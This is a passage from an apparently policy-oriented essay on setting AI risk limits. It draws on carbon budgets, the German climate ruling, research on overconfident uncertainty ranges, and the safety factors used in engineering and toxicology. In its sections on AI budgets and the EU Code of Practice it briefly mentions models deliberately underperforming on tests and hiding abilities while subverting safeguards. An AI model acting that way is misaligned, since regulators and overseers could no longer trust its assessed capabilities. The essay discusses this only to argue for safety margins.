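Between the 2021 report and the 2026 update, the 50% budget fell from 500 to 130 billion tonnes. People emitted about 250 billion tonnes in those six years. Most of the other 120 billion came from updated models, which gave more weight to the warming that follows when air pollution falls. Higher than expected recent temperatures accounted for a few tens of billions more. A government that started from the 2021 figure and subtracted the world's emissions would have believed in January 2026 that 250 billion tonnes were left, almost twice the new estimate.

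In all these revisions the temperature limit and the percentages stayed the same, and only the way they convert to a tonnage changed. The formula keeps its terms separate, so anyone can see which one changed. The revisions would still be awkward for a regulator who had written the tonnage into law.

### The German climate ruling

In 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had to decide how much legal weight to give such a number. The Climate Change Act of 2019 required Germany to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 55% from 1990 levels by 2030, and set annual emission amounts for each sector until then. People in Germany, Bangladesh and Nepal, some of them children, complained to the court that this was too little. The court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) assessed the Act against Article 20a of the constitution, which obliges the state to protect the natural foundations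 of life for future generations. Parliament had adopted the Paris temperature goal in the Act, so the court took that goal as the constitutional standard.

The court then used a tonnage from the German Advisory Council on the Environment, an expert body that advises the government. The council started from the IPCC's 2018 figures and chose a limit of 1.75 °C with a 67% chance of success. It gave Germany a 1.1% share, equal to its share of the world's population, and calculated that the country could emit 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020. The Act allowed a little over 6 billion tonnes by 2030, leaving less than a billion for all later years, roughly enough for one more year. That calculation left out land use and Germany's part of international aviation and shipping.

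The federal government argued that the uncertainties were too large for anyone to draw conclusions from the budget, and the court agreed that they were considerable. The IPCC's 2018 report gave an uncertainty of 400 billion tonnes either way for the climate's response alone, against a global budget of 420 billion for a 67% chance of 1.5 °C. Germany's 1.1% share of that uncertainty is 4.4 billion tonnes, about two-thirds of its national budget. Dividing emissions by population was also a judgement about fairness, and the court accepted that other methods were possible. It concluded that the council's figure could not serve as an "exact numerical benchmark". Since the Act would nearly exhaust the budget by 2030 but not exceed it, the court could not find that the emission amounts violated Article 20a.

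However, the court did not let the government ignore the figure. It noted that the uncertainty ran in both directions, so the true budget could just as well be smaller. It held that legislators have a special duty of care when the science on environmental harm is uncertain. They must consider even mere indications that serious or irreversible harm is possible, if those indications are reliable enough. The IPCC's estimates met this standard because they had gone through quality assurance.

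The court rejected the complaint from people living in Bangladesh and Nepal, but the complainants living in Germany won in part, on a different ground. If the council was right, people after 2030 would face drastic restrictions on almost everything that still produced carbon dioxide. The court could not tell whether this would happen, but it held that the risk was serious enough to require precautions now. It ruled the Act unconstitutional to the extent that it lacked adequate rules for cutting emissions after 2030, and gave Parliament until the end of 2022 to supply them. Within months, Parliament did so, raised the 2030 target to 65%, and brought the date for climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045.

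Buser (2021), in *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity*, calls the operative part of the decision "rather limited" and attributes this to uncertainty about the national budget. That is fair if the test is whether the court enforced the budget figure, but the court still issued an order when the evidence could not support a ruling on that figure. Similarly, an official who cannot show that an AI system breaks a limit could require its developer to prepare for the possibility that it does, for instance by having a tested way to withdraw the system.

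### False precision and the choice of percentage

One criticism of carbon budgets is that a single figure looks more exact than it is. Rogelj and colleagues conceded in 2019 that conflicting estimates had reduced understanding of budgets and enthusiasm for using them to set policy. They argued that much of the conflict was avoidable. Researchers had, for example, measured global temperature in different ways, which could change a budget by more than 400 billion tonnes. If everyone used the same definitions and reported each term of the formula separately, the remaining differences would be easier to explain.

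This answers the complaint about confusion better than the complaint about precision. Agreed definitions do not reduce the uncertainty about delayed warming, and the 1.5 °C budget is now so small that ordinary revisions can reduce it to zero. If past warming were 1.30 °C instead of 1.24 °C, the formula would give a 50% budget of almost exactly zero, and the likely range for past warming runs from 1.0 to 1.5 °C. Budgets for 2 °C are less sensitive to such revisions. The same 0.06 °C would change the 50% budget from 2026, which is 1,050 billion tonnes, by about an eighth.

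The other main dispute is over who picks the percentage. The Paris Agreement specifies temperatures but no probabilities. Rogelj describes both the warming level and the likelihood as "normative choices", meaning that science cannot settle them, and the IPCC lists five percentages without recommending one, so someone else has to choose. In Germany the advisory council picked 67%, and no parliament had voted on that number. The percentage makes a large difference to the budget. For 1.7 °C, the IPCC's 2021 budget is 850 billion tonnes at 50% and 550 billion at 83%. Germany's 1.1% share of the difference is 3.3 billion tonnes, half of what the council said the country had left.

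Critics also object to the 50% figure, which journalists and researchers often quote first. When the 2021 report came out, one critic told Rogelj on Twitter that the figure in effect legitimised another 500 billion tonnes of emissions. Rogelj answered that the panel's task is to assess the evidence openly and comprehensively. That is a reasonable role for the panel, but it leaves the choice of probability to elected bodies, which may not make it. By the cost formula for setting a confidence level, choosing a 50% budget implies that overshooting the limit is no worse than cutting emissions needlessly, while choosing an 83% budget implies that it is about five times worse. Few governments have said which of these judgements they accept.

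Rogelj interprets the 50% budget more mildly, as an even chance that governments will have to tighten their policies later. This interpretation works for the climate because warming is gradual and observable.

### What an AI budget would need

An AI version of the carbon budget would state how much of some measurable quantity developers may build or release while keeping a given harm below its limit with, say, 83% probability. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it, so governments can add tonnes up and divide them among countries. Developers know how much computing power they used to train a model, and testers can score its abilities, but neither measure can be budgeted in the same way. Two models that each solve half the problems in a test are not equivalent to one that solves them all, so their scores cannot be added up. Computing power can be added up, but the same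 amount produces a more capable model as training methods improve.

The most important part missing for AI is the relation between the quantity and the harm. For carbon dioxide, scientists have temperature records since 1850 and many kinds of climate models, and the straight-line relation between total emissions and warming holds up to at least 7,300 billion tonnes, nearly three times what people have emitted so far. The closest thing for AI is SaferAI's set of curves linking benchmark tasks to attackers' chances of success. Those curves record expert judgement, and there is no observed series of harms to check them against.

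Suppose a regulator went ahead anyway. The limit in the running example is 10 in 100,000 a year. If a system carries a risk of 2 in 100,000 and each extra point on a test adds 1 in 100,000, the developer may add eight points. If the regulator knew the risk per point as precisely as scientists know the warming per tonne, to within about 40% either way, the allowance would be between 6 and 13 points. If the risk per point could be ten times higher or lower, the allowance would be anywhere from less than one point to 80. The concerned and sceptical forecasters disagreed by much more than that.

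The relation between test scores and harm would also have to stay the same over time. The harm from a model with a given score depends on who can use it, what safeguards surround it and how well potential victims defend themselves, and all of these can change within months. A model may also underperform on a test on purpose, which would make its score the wrong number to use. A regulator would have to estimate the relation again for each new generation of models, whereas climate scientists have spent more than a decade refining their estimate of the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide.

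The current level of AI risk is also unknown. Scientists can measure how much of the 1.5 °C of warming has already occurred, and at the current rate human-caused warming will reach the limit around 2030. If the carbon budgets turn out to be too generous, this will gradually become clear from measured temperatures. No instrument can measure how close today's AI systems are to a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, and a disaster might be the first clear evidence that an estimate was too low.

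A regulator could adopt other parts of the method now. A legislature can choose the harm and the required percentage, and assessors can keep the terms of their estimates separate and list the uncertainties that their percentages omit. For common, countable harms such as ransomware losses, several years of data on attacks and AI abilities might allow a rough estimate of the missing relation, the damage per step in ability. No such data exist for events that kill 1,000 people, and regulators could collect them only by letting such events happen.

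## How accurate stated uncertainty ranges have been

An upper-bound test works only if assessors' 95th percentiles are accurate. If the true risk exceeds them a quarter of the time, a system that barely passes has a 25% chance of breaking the limit, rather than the 5% the official expects. Nobody can directly check the accuracy of these percentiles for AI catastrophes. But people have stated ranges for other quantities for decades, and researchers have counted how often the true value fell outside them.

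### Calibration and the surprise index

Assessors are calibrated if, over many judgements, the events to which they give an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, call an assessor overconfident if only 70% of those events happen, and underconfident if 95% do. A single outcome shows little about calibration, because about three in ten of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance don't happen.

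Researchers ask people for percentiles of an unknown number, such as the population of a country. The truth should fall outside the range between a person's 1st and 99th percentiles only 2% of the time. The share of true values that fall outside this range is called the surprise index. Researchers also check whether half of the true values lie between the 25th and 75th percentiles. A low surprise index does not by itself show that someone is a good assessor, because anyone can achieve one by giving uselessly wide ranges.

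### What people do when asked for a range

Alpert and Raiffa describe the best-known experiments in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (2013), a chapter that first circulated as a draft in 1969. Their subjects were Harvard students who knew the basics of decision analysis. In the first experiment, they gave different groups different instructions for setting the two ends of the range.

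| What the students had to state | Share of true values that should fall outside | Share that did |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 99th percentiles | 2% | 46% |
| 0.1th and 99.9th percentiles | 0.2% | 40% |
| Minimum and maximum possible values | None | 47% |
| "Astonishingly" low and high values | Not defined | 38% |

The students' ranges missed the true value about equally often, whatever confidence level the researchers asked for. A regulator who raises the required confidence from 95% to 99% may therefore get nearly the same number from assessors, now labelled 99%.

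Alpert and Raiffa then tried training three more groups, which estimated ten quantities, received a detailed report on their mistakes, were urged to spread out their extreme values, and estimated ten more. In two groups the surprise index fell from 39% to 23%, and in the third from 21% to 9%. Even after training, the best group missed more than four times as often as it should have.

Giving people data does not necessarily help. In a 1973 experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues review, 31 people each answered 14 questions, such as the level of the consumer price index at the end of 1970, with years of past figures in front of them. The true value fell outside their stated ranges 42% of the time. On 11 of the questions, a range from the lowest to the highest past value would have contained it.

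How the question is asked may matter more. In another experiment, people who stated percentiles had a surprise index of 34%. The index was 5% for people who estimated the probability that a quantity exceeded a given value, for instance that Canada had more than 25 million people. The groups had only seven to nine people each, and some weather forecasters did better with percentiles. Still, with little extra effort, an official could ask assessors for both their 95th percentile and the chance that the risk exceeds 1 in 10,000 a year, and follow up on any answers that conflict.

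Weather forecasters show that good calibration is possible. In two experiments, forecasters gave ranges for the next day's highest temperature that should have missed 25% of the time and actually missed 27% and 21% of the time. They made such forecasts daily and learned the answer within a day. People who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe get no such feedback. Experience does not guarantee good calibration, however. In a third study, weather forecasters who estimated temperatures and rainfall up to five days ahead had a surprise index of 30%.

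### Errors in science and long-range forecasts

Students answering trivia questions may be a poor guide to how experts perform in their own field. In their 1986 article *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared physicists' old measurements and stated errors with later, better values. One of their cases was the speed of light. In 1929 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,796 kilometres per second, give or take 4, a range that includes the accepted value of 299,792. In 1941, with more measurements to draw on, he recommended 299,776, again give or take 4, which was off by four times its stated error.

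Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, did the same on a much larger scale, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories. Bailey took pairs of measurements of the same quantity and divided the difference between them by their combined stated uncertainty. If errors followed a bell curve, about 0.3% of pairs would differ by more than three times that uncertainty. The actual share was 7% to 8% in medicine, nuclear physics and particle physics, and 23% in the laboratory comparisons. For seven fundamental constants, including the speed of light, it was 14%. Under a bell curve, differences of more than five times the uncertainty would occur about once in 1.7 million pairs, but they made up 2% of pairs in medicine and 12% in the laboratory comparisons.

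Some of these errors came from causes nobody had thought of. For five years, physicists at a large collider near Geneva did not know that electric current leaking from a local railway was disturbing their measurements of a particle's mass. Others were blunders. One laboratory reported a radioactivity of 139,352 units, with an uncertainty of 0.82, for water whose true value was about 31. Bailey also found that physics measurements published close together in time agreed more than those published far apart, which suggests physicists shared methods or expectations. The best national laboratories had far fewer extreme disagreements when they compared physical standards such as lengths and masses, but not when they measured chemicals in samples such as fish or steel.

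Stated uncertainty ranges have been less accurate for forecasts than for measurements. *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (Shlyakhter, 1994) compared old physics results with newer ones at least four times as precise. Errors exceeded twice the stated standard deviation 15% to 30% of the time, compared with the 5% implied by a bell curve. United Nations population projections and US government energy projections had much larger errors relative to their stated ranges. The published figures understate the problem because Shlyakhter left out the worst misses. A companion paper, *Statistics of Past Errors as a Source of Safety Factors*, excluded more than a quarter of the energy projections because they were too far off.

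The energy forecasters' ranges were too narrow, but their errors fell about equally above and below their forecasts. This matters for a risk limit because a range that is too narrow needs a different correction from a central estimate that is too low.

### Reactors, Space Shuttles and a bomb

The most thorough early test of a catastrophic risk estimate concerns nuclear reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty of about a factor of five either way.

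Three years later the commission published an outside review, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were "certain that the error bands are understated", but could not say by how much. The study team had too little data, had used some unsound statistics, and had dealt poorly with failures that share a cause, such as one fire that disables several safety systems. It had also ignored operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which raised the estimate. Harold Lewis, who chaired the review, said in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that the study's director, Norman Rasmussen, seemed to agree about the uncertainty.

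Consultants at Science Applications, Inc., working for the electricity industry, estimated in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. If both corrections apply to the upper half of the range, they almost cancel, leaving the top of the range about where it was.

Reactors worldwide have since run for a total of roughly 20,000 years. At the study's central figure of 1 in 20,000 a year, one core should have melted. Five did: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is 1 in 4,000 a year, exactly the top of the study's range. The comparison is rough, because the study covered only American reactors of the 1970s and Chernobyl was a Soviet design. The three Fukushima cores also melted after a single earthquake and tsunami. Lewis and colleagues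 had been unconvinced that earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. If Fukushima counts as one accident, the total is three, and the study's rate gives an 8% chance of at least that many. The one American melt is weak evidence by itself, since the study's rate gives a 22% chance of at least one in the roughly 5,000 years American reactors have run. The record therefore supports the reviewers' complaint about the range, and it counts heavily against the consultants' view that the central figure was 12 times too high.

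NASA managers' central estimate of the risk of losing a Space Shuttle was far too low. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Challenger, reported that managers put the chance at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers had been right, and 39% if the engineers had been right. A factor-of-ten range around the managers' estimate would not have helped, because its top would still have been 1 in 10,000.

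The 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test, in which scientists made a wrong assumption about lithium, combined the two errors. They thought the yield could be anywhere from 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual explosion was nearly twice the top of that range. *When the uncertainty about the model is higher* argues that in such a case, widening the whole range works better than assigning slightly more probability to extreme results. But nobody in 1954 had a reason to widen the range by the right amount, because they did not know that the lithium mattered.

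### Forecasts of AI progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 specialists and superforecasters estimated risks to humanity and the chances of nearer-term events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores for the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by September 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened on three tests of AI ability and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

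| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply a combined chance of about 1 in 32,000, and the specialists' about 1 in 500. But all four depended on how fast AI improved, so they were closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. An assessor who misjudges the speed of AI progress will make related errors throughout a risk model.

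The forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes (superforecasters) or 0.60 million tonnes (specialists) of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. They also expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was. An official therefore cannot assume that forecasters generally underestimate change.

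Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change or to predict that current trends would continue. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen. This is a problem for scoring catastrophe forecasts, because a forecaster who gives every disaster zero probability will score very well until one occurs.

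In the tournament, the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of catastrophic risk were all close to zero. A regulator who picked the most accurate forecasters would still have to choose between their conflicting estimates of that risk.

In July 2026 a language model caught up with superforecasters, the best human forecasters, on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. This is a reason to take AIRO's forecasts seriously, although accuracy on ForecastBench's ordinary questions may not carry over to catastrophes.

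### Were the famous cases chosen because they went wrong?

People remember Challenger and Castle Bravo because they ended badly. If a team estimates a risk at 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 100,000, nothing happens and nobody writes about the mistake. A list of famous failures would therefore make experts seem to underestimate risk even if they overestimated it just as often.

Experts have also sometimes been too worried, as with the heart risks that led the FDA to demand large trials of diabetes drugs. In laboratory studies, people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Scholars disagree about whether national security officials are too sure of themselves or too timid. Friedman (2025) says in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* that it is notoriously hard to tell which problem is more common, partly because most of the officials' judgements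 cannot be marked right or wrong.

The objection weakens claims about central estimates much more than claims about ranges. Bailey included quantities because scientists had measured them at least five times, whether or not the results agreed, and Shlyakhter excluded the largest errors, yet both found ranges that were far too narrow. The belief that experts underestimate catastrophic risks depends on a few cases, and the energy forecasts and the 2022 tournament contain errors in both directions. An official has good grounds to widen an AI risk range but weaker grounds to raise its central estimate.

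The AI results give some reason to raise the central risk estimate. The institute's 2026 panel estimated that a catastrophe by 2030 is about twelve times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress, so people who expect slow progress will probably give lower risk estimates too. But people who underestimate an AI's mathematics score won't necessarily underestimate how many people it will kill, and better AI could also strengthen defences.

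### Correcting a range by past errors

The simplest correction is to widen the stated range until it would have captured the right share of past outcomes. An analyst collects old estimates whose true values are now known and divides each error by the standard deviation the assessor stated. Suppose one true value in twenty was more than 2.43 standard deviations above the central estimate, rather than the 1.645 a bell curve implies. The assessors' ranges were then too narrow by a factor of 2.43 / 1.645, or about 1.48.

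In the running example, the median risk is 1 in 100,000 a year with an error factor of 10. The correction multiplies the standard deviation of the logarithm by 1.48, which raises the error factor from 10 to 10^1.48, or about 30. The 95th percentile rises from 10 in 100,000, exactly at the limit, to about 30 in 100,000, three times the limit. The 5th percentile falls by the same factor, from 1 in a million to about 1 in 3 million.

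The correction can also change the shape of the curve. Shlyakhter assumed that assessors understate their standard deviation by a factor that varies randomly between estimates. Most estimates are then nearly right and a few are badly wrong, so the combined curve has a heavier tail than a bell curve. A parameter, *u*, sets how heavy the tail is, and it was about 1 for physical measurements and about 3 for population and energy forecasts. At *u* = 1, a 95% range has to extend 3.8 stated standard deviations either way instead of 1.96.

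The table applies these corrections to the running example, where the limit is 10 in 100,000. It also adds a correction for a range that has the right width but a centre three times too low.

| Estimate (per 100,000 a year) | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | Chance that the risk exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated, error factor 10 | 1 | 2.7 | 10 | 5% |
| Range widened to error factor 30 | 1 | 8.5 | 30 | 13% |
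| Centre tripled, error factor 10 | 3 | 8.0 | 30 | 19% |
| Heavier tail, *u* = 1 | 1 | about 140 | about 70 | 17% |

An official who uses the mean or the 95th percentile gets almost the same answer whether the range was too narrow or its centre too low, while the median changes only if the centre was too low. The heavier tail affects the mean most, raising it about fiftyfold. Nearly all of that increase comes from a small chance of very high risks, and the mean would be infinite if the calculation did not cap risk at 1. Adding a heavy tail can therefore determine whether the mean exceeds the limit, regardless of the other evidence.

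The choice of past record matters just as much. If AI risk estimates are as unreliable as energy forecasts, with *u* = 3, the 95th percentile rises above 5% a year, and hardly any system could pass an upper-bound test. If they are as reliable as physical measurements, the 95th percentile is about 70 in 100,000 a year. There is no record of AI catastrophe estimates to show which is closer. Shlyakhter recommends using the data set that most closely resembles the case, but acknowledges that usually only partly relevant ones are available. Forecasts of how people and technology will behave seem closer to AI risk than measurements of a particle's mass, which favors a large correction.

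A uniform correction is also unfair to careful assessors, because it widens their ranges a second time if they have already allowed for overconfidence. For this reason Shlyakhter wants analysts to state the correction separately and apply it only after finishing the ordinary estimate, so that anyone can reverse it. Shlyakhter would often prefer the experts to make the correction themselves. Alpert and Raiffa warned, in a draft passage that appears in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), that telling everyone to widen their ranges is not good enough, because errors vary so much between people and between questions; Cooke's seed questions address the differences between people.

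Companies could start building a better record now by stating 90% ranges, before each release, for things they will learn within months, such as the new model's scores on dangerous-capability tests or the number of serious incidents in its first half-year. After several releases, a regulator could count how often the results fell outside the ranges and calculate a correction for each company. Verbal ratings such as "low" cannot provide this record. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* argues that no one can know how far to trust an expert's confidence unless it is stated explicitly and checked against experience.

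## Safety factors and uncertainty factors

Widening a range by the right amount requires a record of past errors. Engineers and toxicologists often lacked one, so they left a margin between what they expected and what they allowed. Engineers usually set the margin with a safety factor, which multiplies a load or divides a strength. Toxicologists divide a tested dose by an uncertainty factor for each gap in their knowledge. European rules for advanced AI also call for a margin but let the companies choose its size.

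### How a multiplier replaces a calculation

Suppose a steel floor beam has to carry 100 kilonewtons of permanent weight and up to 50 kilonewtons of people and furniture. Under the usual American design method, the engineer multiplies the permanent load by 1.2 and the variable load by 1.6, because the weight of concrete is easier to predict than what future tenants will bring in. That gives 200 kilonewtons. The engineer then counts only 90% of the beam's calculated strength, to allow for weak steel and imperfect formulas. The beam needs a calculated strength of at least 222 kilonewtons, about one and a half times the 150 the engineer expects it to carry. The engineer reaches this figure without calculating the chance of a collapse.

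In a 1980 report for the US National Bureau of Standards, Bruce Ellingwood and colleagues estimated how reliable ordinary buildings already were and picked load factors that would make new ones about as reliable. The American load standard now sets a target failure probability of roughly 3 in 100,000 a year for each part of an ordinary building that would fail gradually. A single multiplier works for thousands of beams because the beams, and the errors people make about them, are much alike.

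A safety factor gives less protection when a case is more uncertain than the ones it was meant for. Suppose a structure's strength is typically twice its load, and the error in that ratio follows a lognormal distribution. The load exceeds the strength in about 1 case in 3,800 if the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.2 (an error of roughly 20%), and in about 1 case in 96 if it is 0.3.

An official who applied a safety factor of ten to the running example's limit would pass only systems with a median risk of 1 in 100,000 or less. If the uncertainty is lognormal, as in the earlier example, a system that barely passed would have a 5% chance of breaking the limit with an error factor of 10, and a 21% chance with an error factor of 100. Choosing a safety factor therefore involves an assumption about how uncertain the estimates are.

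### Toxicology's factors of ten

In 1954 Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the FDA proposed that toxicologists set limits for food additives by finding the highest dose that does animals no harm in a long study and dividing it by 100. If rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, people should get no more than 0.5. Lehman and Fitzhugh argued that people might be more sensitive than rats, that sick people might be more sensitive than healthy ones, and that several chemicals might act together. They did not derive the 100 from data. Later toxicologists interpreted it as a factor of ten for the difference between animals and people, multiplied by another ten for differences among people.

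The EPA uses these two factors to set reference doses, which are daily amounts that people can probably take in for a lifetime without harm, leaving cancer aside. It can apply up to three more: one if the animal study was short, one if every tested dose did some harm, and one if important kinds of study are missing. Each factor is usually 10, or 3 if there is partial evidence. The 3 is the square root of 10, rounded, so two factors of 3 are multiplied to give 10, not 9.

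If five gaps each needed the full factor of ten, the total would be 100,000. A 2002 EPA review recommended capping the total at 3,000. It also advised the agency not to set a reference dose if four or more gaps needed the full factor of ten, and to wait for better studies instead.

Companies can sometimes replace part of a factor with evidence. In 1993 the toxicologist Andrew Renwick proposed splitting the tenfold animal-to-human factor into 4, for differences in how quickly the body absorbs and clears a chemical, and 2.5, for differences in how strongly its tissues react. If experiments show that people clear a chemical as quickly as rats do, the 4 becomes 1 and the usual total factor of 100 falls to 25.

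Congress wrote a default of this kind into law. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 requires the EPA to apply an extra tenfold margin for infants and children when it sets limits on pesticide residues in food. In the rat example, this reduces the allowed dose from 0.5 to 0.05 milligrams. The EPA may use a different margin only if "reliable data" show that it would be safe for children, so the stricter margin applies when such data are missing. The agency has since reduced or dropped the extra factor for many pesticides, and critics say it does so too readily.

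### What happens when factors multiply

Multiplying cautious factors gives a result more cautious than any of them. Suppose the true correction for each gap is uncertain and follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 and a 95th percentile of 10. Dividing by ten is then enough for any one gap 95% of the time. If the gaps are independent, the standard deviations of their logarithms combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The logarithm of the total correction for *n* gaps therefore has only √*n* times the spread of a single gap, so

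joint 95th percentile = 10^√*n*.

| Number of gaps | Tens multiplied together | Joint 95th percentile | Chance that the true correction exceeds the multiplied tens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 5% |
| 2 | 100 | 26 | 1% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 54 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.05% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 172 | 0.01% |

With four gaps, dividing by 10,000 is a hundred times stricter than 95% confidence requires. An agency that multiplies all its factors demands much more confidence for poorly studied chemicals than for well-studied ones, probably without having decided to.

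The calculation depends on the gaps being independent. If each pair has a correlation of *r*, the joint 95th percentile is 10 raised to the power √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*). For four gaps with a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1,450 instead of 100. If the gaps are perfectly correlated, it is 10,000, so multiplying the tens is correct. The median of 1 is also an assumption. People usually clear chemicals more slowly than rats do, so the typical correction for the gap between rats and people is larger than 1.

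The calculation also covers only the gaps on the list. Suppose there is a fifth gap that nobody has noticed, with a 95th percentile of 1,000. An agency that divided by the "correct" 100 would then fall short 18% of the time, compared with about 3% for one that divided by 10,000. The excess caution from multiplying factors of ten gives some protection against unknown problems, though nobody chose its size for that purpose.

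### Hazards nobody can quantify

In their 2011 article *Should Probabilistic Design Replace Safety Factors?*, Neelke Doorn and Sven Ove Hansson argued that engineers need safety factors as well as probabilistic analysis. The factors allow for heavier loads and weaker materials than expected, and statistics can often describe both. But they also allow for wrong theories of how things break, unknown ways of breaking, and human error in design. Nobody can assign meaningful probabilities to these, so a purely probabilistic design leaves them out. Doorn and Hansson considered probabilities useful for setting priorities and comparing safety measures, but argued that in most applications a probabilistic analysis does not give an objective chance of failure.

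A safety factor helps against an unknown hazard only if the extra strength happens to resist it. In 1940 the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in a wind of about 42 miles an hour, although it could withstand the steady pressure of much stronger winds. The wind had made the light, flexible deck twist, a motion its designers had not considered, so a larger safety factor on the steady wind load would have been the wrong remedy.

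Critics also object that the size of a factor is mostly convention. Aircraft makers in many countries design for 1.5 times the highest load they expect in service, and a common explanation is that this figure matched the properties of 1930s aluminium alloys. Passenger lift ropes have factors of roughly 8 to 12. If a hazard is unknown, nobody can show whether a given factor is large enough for it.

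Safety factors set by convention can be defended on the grounds that experience can correct them. If a factor for buildings were too low, some would collapse and engineers would raise it. Toxicologists get weaker feedback, because a slight rise in liver disease is hard to trace to one additive, and AI developers would get no such feedback before a catastrophe. Doorn and Hansson's argument is therefore a good reason to have a margin for AI, but it doesn't help us choose how large the margin should be.

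### The margin in the EU Code of Practice

AI companies can meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, according to the Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

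Measure 4.1 of that chapter covers how a company decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. The company defines measurable "risk tiers", mainly by what a model can do, and explains how it will use them. It then applies its criteria to each risk, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must be "appropriate" and take into account the limits, changes and uncertainties of three things:

- **The sources of risk.** The example is a model that becomes more capable after the assessment.
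- **The assessment.** The examples are tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, and the historical accuracy of similar assessments.
- **The safeguards.** The examples are safeguards that people get around, switch off or subvert.

The measure does not specify the margin's size, or a method or unit for calculating it. Companies may also express the risk in words, such as "moderate", which cannot be divided by a numerical factor. The official wording would allow a margin of 1% or a thousandfold, as long as the company can argue that it is appropriate.

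If a company did use numbers, it would run into the compounding problem. Suppose it applied a factor of ten for each of the three items to the running example's limit. Together, the factors would require an estimated risk below 1 in 10 million a year. If the items were independent, an estimate below 1 in 540,000 would be enough for 95% confidence that the risk met the limit. But they probably are not independent, since a model that hid its abilities from testers might also subvert its safeguards. With a correlation of 0.5, the estimate would have to be below 1 in 2.8 million.

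The mention of historical accuracy is the most useful part for choosing the size of a margin. A developer could measure the gap between each past model's test score at release and the best score anyone got from it in the following six months. If the next model is like the earlier ones, the chance that its gap will exceed all *n* earlier gaps is 1/(*n* + 1). A margin equal to the largest gap among 19 past models would therefore be enough 95% of the time. Few companies have 19 comparable models, but several could pool their records. This margin would cover later improvements and weak testing, which developers can observe, but not a model that is still hiding capabilities after six months.

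One reason to leave the size of the margin open is that the Code covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, and the same number is unlikely to suit all of them. But American pesticide law handles a similar variety by setting a default and letting companies argue for less, and the European Commission could do the same for AI. For now, its AI Office, which supervises these models, has to judge each margin separately. Measure 7.2 requires companies to report details of their margins to the Office before release, so it can at least compare margins across companies.

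METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample policy to help developers follow the Code. Its passage on margins repeats the official list almost word for word and gives no number. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the Code. Its entries for Measure 4.1 describe how the companies set their thresholds and mention no safety margin at any of them. Anthropic and Google have since revised their policies.

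### The buffers developers have used

The clearest numeric margin came two years before the Code. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised stronger safeguards for any model that could substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe. It aimed to design warning tests that would trigger before a model reached that point, with a sixfold buffer in "effective compute". Effective compute is roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better training methods. Anthropic would repeat the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch other improvements.

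The buffer had to be larger than the interval between tests. Suppose the warning tests trigger when effective compute reaches 1 unit, a model becomes dangerous at 6, and testing is repeated at least every time effective compute quadruples. A model tested at 0.99 units would not trigger the tests, but it would at the next round, which comes by 3.96 units, about a third below the danger point. Training could therefore continue while the testers worked.

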